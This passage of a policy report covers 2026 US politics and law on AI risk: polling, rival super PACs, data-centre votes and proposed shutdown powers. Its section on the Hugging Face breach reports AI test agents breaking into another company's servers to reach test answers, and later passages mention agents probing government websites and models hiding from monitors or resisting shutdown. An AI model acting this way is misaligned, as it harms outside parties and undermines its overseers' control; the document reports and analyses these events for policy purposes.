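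Support for a pause also depends on how the question is worded. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent to continue it. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28 percent, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44 to 40. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, asked about an immediate one until safety was proven, and just under two-thirds were in favour. That condition makes a pause sound more reasonable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

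Few people had been voting on the fear that AI could end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2 percent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

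This was in early June, before most of the year's incidents and warnings. A low ranking can also be rational, since a voter may see no difference between the candidates on AI or doubt that either could do anything about it.

### The rival committees

In August 2025, more than a year before the elections, AI industry investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The network supports light federal regulation, and its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

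Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to oppose it. Their group supports stricter federal rules and defends state laws. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI safety law. He announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him.

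Money does not obviously explain his defeat, because his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Politico's post-election report (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), nevertheless describes him as buried by the industry's money.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give to it again. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) had already reported that the industry's spending was making AI a more visible issue for voters.

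The table gives the two networks' November results from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
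| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

Leading the Future did much worse than its success rate suggests, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

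Some of the winners did not agree with the network either. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so these victories do not show that voters chose them for their views on AI. Both networks had also largely stopped backing candidates directly in general elections. Musk spent more than $445 million, several times the two networks' combined spending, mostly to help Republicans. In September he had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which the Republican president rejected.

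### Why the data-centre votes measured something else

On the same day, towns and cities voted on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI. Voters approved 44 measures restricting them, including 21 in Ohio, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Developers won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ slightly. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's total for the whole year as 46 of 47 decided measures.

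These votes show that people don't want data centres near them, but not that they fear a catastrophe. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people on the doorstep kept bringing up their utility bills. Others complained about noise, water and air pollution, and wanted a say in what companies built in their town. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told Fox 2 Detroit that concern about data centres was tied to the cost of living and local taxes, but warned against assuming that it had decided any candidate's race. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate kinds of hostility to AI.

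A vote against a local data centre is also a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can build somewhere else. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That was about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to add by 2027.

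In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. But the question combined the two subjects, so somebody worried about an electricity bill could give the same answer as somebody worried about extinction.

Local opposition could still help people who fear a catastrophe. The German movement against nuclear power grew partly out of winegrowers' worries about steam. The Common Dreams essay similarly argues that the public has some power over AI companies because data centres need permits, land and grid connections. But it opposes a general ban on data centres, because hospitals and other services need them too.

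### Where the parties stood in December 2026

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Democrats had won control of Congress in November and wanted to act on AI, but had not agreed on how far to go. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and stop building data centres nationwide. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, also called for a pause and a ban.

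Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" on the most advanced AI until the government required safeguards and tests. Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots and set federal technical standards. Other Democrats were closer to the industry. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future had supported with nearly $600,000, said federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness.

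Democratic strategists thought the issue would help them in the 2028 presidential election. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, set aside another $1.1 million to study how to talk to voters about AI. One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, said Trump's position had given the party a lead on the issue (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). He may have been too confident, because an Associated Press poll in October had found that although 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few thought either party was better at dealing with it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

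The Republicans were more openly divided. Trump, most of the party's leaders in Congress and the Pentagon wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, while Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson were sceptical. In the October poll, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. The American Conservative had predicted in September that by 2028 the Republicans would probably be the party of unrestricted AI and the Democrats the party of scepticism.

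That had not fully happened by December, and the remaining Republican sceptics mattered because the Democrats could not regulate AI without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, had already distanced himself from Trump's position, and many people expected him to run for president in 2028.

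## Laws, agreements and emergency plans for an AI catastrophe

Congress had not set safety rules for advanced AI by early December 2026, but the European Union and California had laws in force, and New York's was about to take effect. These laws are mostly meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Governments have done much less to prepare for the harm one would cause, and most of their recent proposals concern a single emergency measure, the power to make a company shut down its AI.

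### Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe

| Instrument | Main duties | Who enforces it | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general, up to $1 million a violation | January 2026 |
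| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but report within 72 hours | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside evaluator, a board committee | Nobody | Signed September 2026 |

The European law is the only one of the four that lets officials take a model off the market. But its developer could still train the model further or use it in an office in San Francisco. This is a large gap, because a company's most capable system is often one it has not released yet.

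California's full rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general enforces the law, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. The European maximum is at least 15 times as high. California's law therefore depends mostly on companies not wanting to be caught breaking a public promise.

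The White House accord also consists of promises. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board would oversee the arrangement.

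The accord names no government auditor and no common way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that officials assign the auditors instead. The accord's main advantage is that it could bring outside evaluators into the companies sooner than a law could.

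In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine powerful models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### Bills in Congress

Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress want to make such promises compulsory. In November they published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading laboratories. It would also add civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could still adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*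 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

By contrast, the original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from creating new duties for AI developers on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That could have frozen California's rules when its governor wanted to tighten them. In November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

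Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has much harsher penalties. The government could break up companies that violated it and imprison their executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The article also notes that regulators would first need a legal definition of superintelligence. This is a serious difficulty, because a company facing such penalties would dispute whether its system met the definition.

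### Who could order a shutdown?

Sanders called AI a national emergency in early December, but Gioino points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) that only the president can declare one. A declaration would let the president use powers, such as controls on foreign transactions, that Congress wrote for other crises. The Commerce Department had already used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Neither power suits a system that has escaped its developer's control.

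The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power for that situation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and had earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to remain able to slow, restrict or shut down its system, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

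After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order the company to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would not hold a switch. The company would also preserve its records and warn users where it could, and officials would then check that it had complied.

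In California, Newsom vetoed a similar idea in 2024 but revived it in September 2026, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). His administration published detailed recommendations in November. Some British members of Parliament have proposed a third version as an amendment to a cyber security bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | British amendment |
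|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | State officials | Secretary of state |
| When | After a covered incident has occurred | When a catastrophe or loss of control threatens | When AI poses a catastrophic risk |
| What it applies to | The developer's system | The developer's system | AI systems or whole data centres |
| How a company can object | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Go to court, with the order in force meanwhile | Go to the High Court |
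| Status | In a House committee in late November | Governor's draft, not yet law | Proposed without government support |

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would work more slowly than its title suggests, because the secretary must first find that an incident "has occurred". The delay is less of a problem because an incident does not always require deaths or damage. It would be enough for a system to hide its actions from monitors or interfere with a shutdown. But the secretary could not act on strong evidence that a system was about to do any of these things. California's approach seems better here, because officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent threat.

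UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says state officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and cancel the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency office would then investigate the incident. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The cap would be preventive, whereas a shutdown would usually come after something had gone wrong.

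Whoever holds the power to order a shutdown would have to decide how likely the danger must be before using it. Suppose a shutdown would cost the economy $10 billion but save 100,000 lives if the danger was real. At $7.9 million a life, the value used in the study of Germany's reactor closures, those lives would be worth $790 billion, so a shutdown would be justified if the chance of real danger was above about 1.3 percent. But if officials acted whenever the chance was that high, most of their orders could turn out to be false alarms, and most officials would lose their jobs after several of them.

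Backup systems would make a false alarm less expensive. If hospitals and banks could switch to an older model, and a shutdown therefore cost only $1 billion, it would be worth ordering at a 0.13 percent chance. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider requiring such backups and whether a shutdown could disrupt vital infrastructure. This part of the bill gets little attention, but it matters because an official who fears the cost of a false alarm will probably wait too long to order a shutdown.

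The fines may also be too low for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $40 billion a year would make that much in less than five hours.

Neither American proposal was law in early December. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before its term ended on 3 January. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom asked California's lawmakers to pass his proposal within 30 days, before he left office. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

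### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public on 21 July. It said the agents had used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and had gained access to the answers to test problems in Hugging Face's database, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). METR published an independent investigation about five weeks later, on 26 August, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

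OpenAI disclosed the breach a day after discovering that its agents were involved. California's 15-day limit would have given it until 4 August, and the 48-hour limit that the governor's advisers recommend would have given it until 22 July. But that discovery came nine days after the attack began, and no reporting deadline would have made it come sooner. Outside evaluators with continuous access to a company's systems might have discovered the involvement earlier, if they were monitoring the right systems.

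California's law also may not have required a report at all. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Widening the definition of a critical safety incident would therefore do more good than shortening the deadline.

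The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and Broadband Breakfast notes that this one began in such a test. The red-teaming exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a real company's servers are not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so while the agents were still active, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the breach was excluded.

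Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to this one incident. That seems wrong, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The date may also explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders and announced it publicly. When a target doesn't notice an intrusion, or doesn't report it, the public depends on the developer to reveal what happened. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer. By November, California's attorney general was suing OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is far too slow to serve as an emergency response.

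### Preparing for the harm itself

A shutdown could stop an attack from getting worse, but people would still need help with the damage already done. The main American law on this, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, predates the current alarm about AI. It required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess the danger of global catastrophes over the next thirty years, including those that new technologies might cause. It also required them to plan how to meet civilians' basic needs in such a catastrophe and to test the plan in an exercise.

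RAND, a research organisation, published the assessment, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, in 2024. It found that AI could make some of the other dangers worse. Britain has been slower to treat AI as a possible emergency. Its 2023 National Risk Register listed AI among "chronic" risks, which develop slowly, not among the sudden disasters it describes in detail.

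RAND thinks AI could worsen other dangers. If so, all-hazards planning suits many AI catastrophes rather well, although it left the United States without the special shelters that a nuclear war would require. People would need vaccines and masks if someone used AI to design a virus, and generators, clean water and fuel if AI agents disabled the power grid. All-hazards planning would not help much against a system that kept resisting every attempt to contain it, because recovery cannot start while the attack continues.

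Governments have rehearsed mainly for cyberattacks. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. Such an exercise is an easy way to find out who would contact whom, but it can't show whether a company could shut down a model running in thousands of places.

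Under the California governor's plan, independent specialists would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Companies would also have to agree with their cloud providers on how to stop training runs and disable agents. The British amendment would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

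California has also begun some preparations that do not require new emergency powers. In August its government announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and vital services detect and respond to AI cyberattacks (Governor of California, 2026). The California Legislature has given the state's cybersecurity centre until 1 January 2027 to write a guide to cooperation on such attacks.

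State law also calls on the emergency office to analyse, as appropriate, how generative AI could threaten vital infrastructure, including in ways that might cause mass casualties. But the analysis goes to the governor under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 11549.65*. The public hears even less about individual incidents, which developers report through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the public records law, but from 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without companies' names.

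The Kill Switch Act would likewise keep companies' unpublished information secret. The secretary would have to report each shutdown order to Congress, and the company would have to warn its users as far as practicable, but the bill does not require anyone to advise anyone else on what to do. Some secrecy is justified because a full report could help the next attacker, but that is a poor reason not to prepare advice on, for example, how to get money or medicine if the usual systems stop working.

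A new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. According to Lau and colleagues, it would use its members' contacts to find out what had happened and advise Congress. This could make Congress better informed, but the group would have no power to give orders.

On 25 September the American government also announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. This could prevent a war if one government mistook the other country's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But a government can only warn the other once it knows that the agents came from its own country, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own.

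### Would emergency plans excuse further development?

Some supporters of emergency powers see them as a way to continue developing AI more safely. When Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, he said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", as long as humans can still control it. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, wants development to stop first. The group modelled its demand for a halt on the nuclear freeze. Aroneanu told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws.

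The two positions are compatible. A pause on new models would not switch off those companies already run, so the country would still need an emergency plan. The government would also need inspectors and a way to check that a company had stopped, and the Kill Switch Act would provide for both. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, hopes to use emergency powers for prevention too. He supports the British amendment partly because it would let the government intervene if it believed someone was building superintelligence in Britain.

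Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a version of the moral hazard objection. He told Reason that a mandatory kill switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies met the government's rules and then stopped trying. He also thinks the government very probably couldn't use the power quickly enough.

Both of his points could be right, which would be worse than if only one were. If shutdowns stopped only one catastrophe in ten, an 11 percent increase in risk would cancel the benefit, by the same arithmetic as for shelters. California's officials concede that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, so a success rate that low is plausible for the systems people fear most.

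Thierer's objection is therefore a good reason to keep other safety rules alongside a kill switch, but a weaker reason to do without the switch. The companies were already developing these systems as fast as they could when no government had the power to shut them down, so it is hard to see how that power would lead them to take much more risk. The objection seems more worrying when applied to Congress. Members who have voted for a kill switch can tell voters that they have dealt with the danger, and may then feel less pressure to pass measures that would make an emergency less likely.
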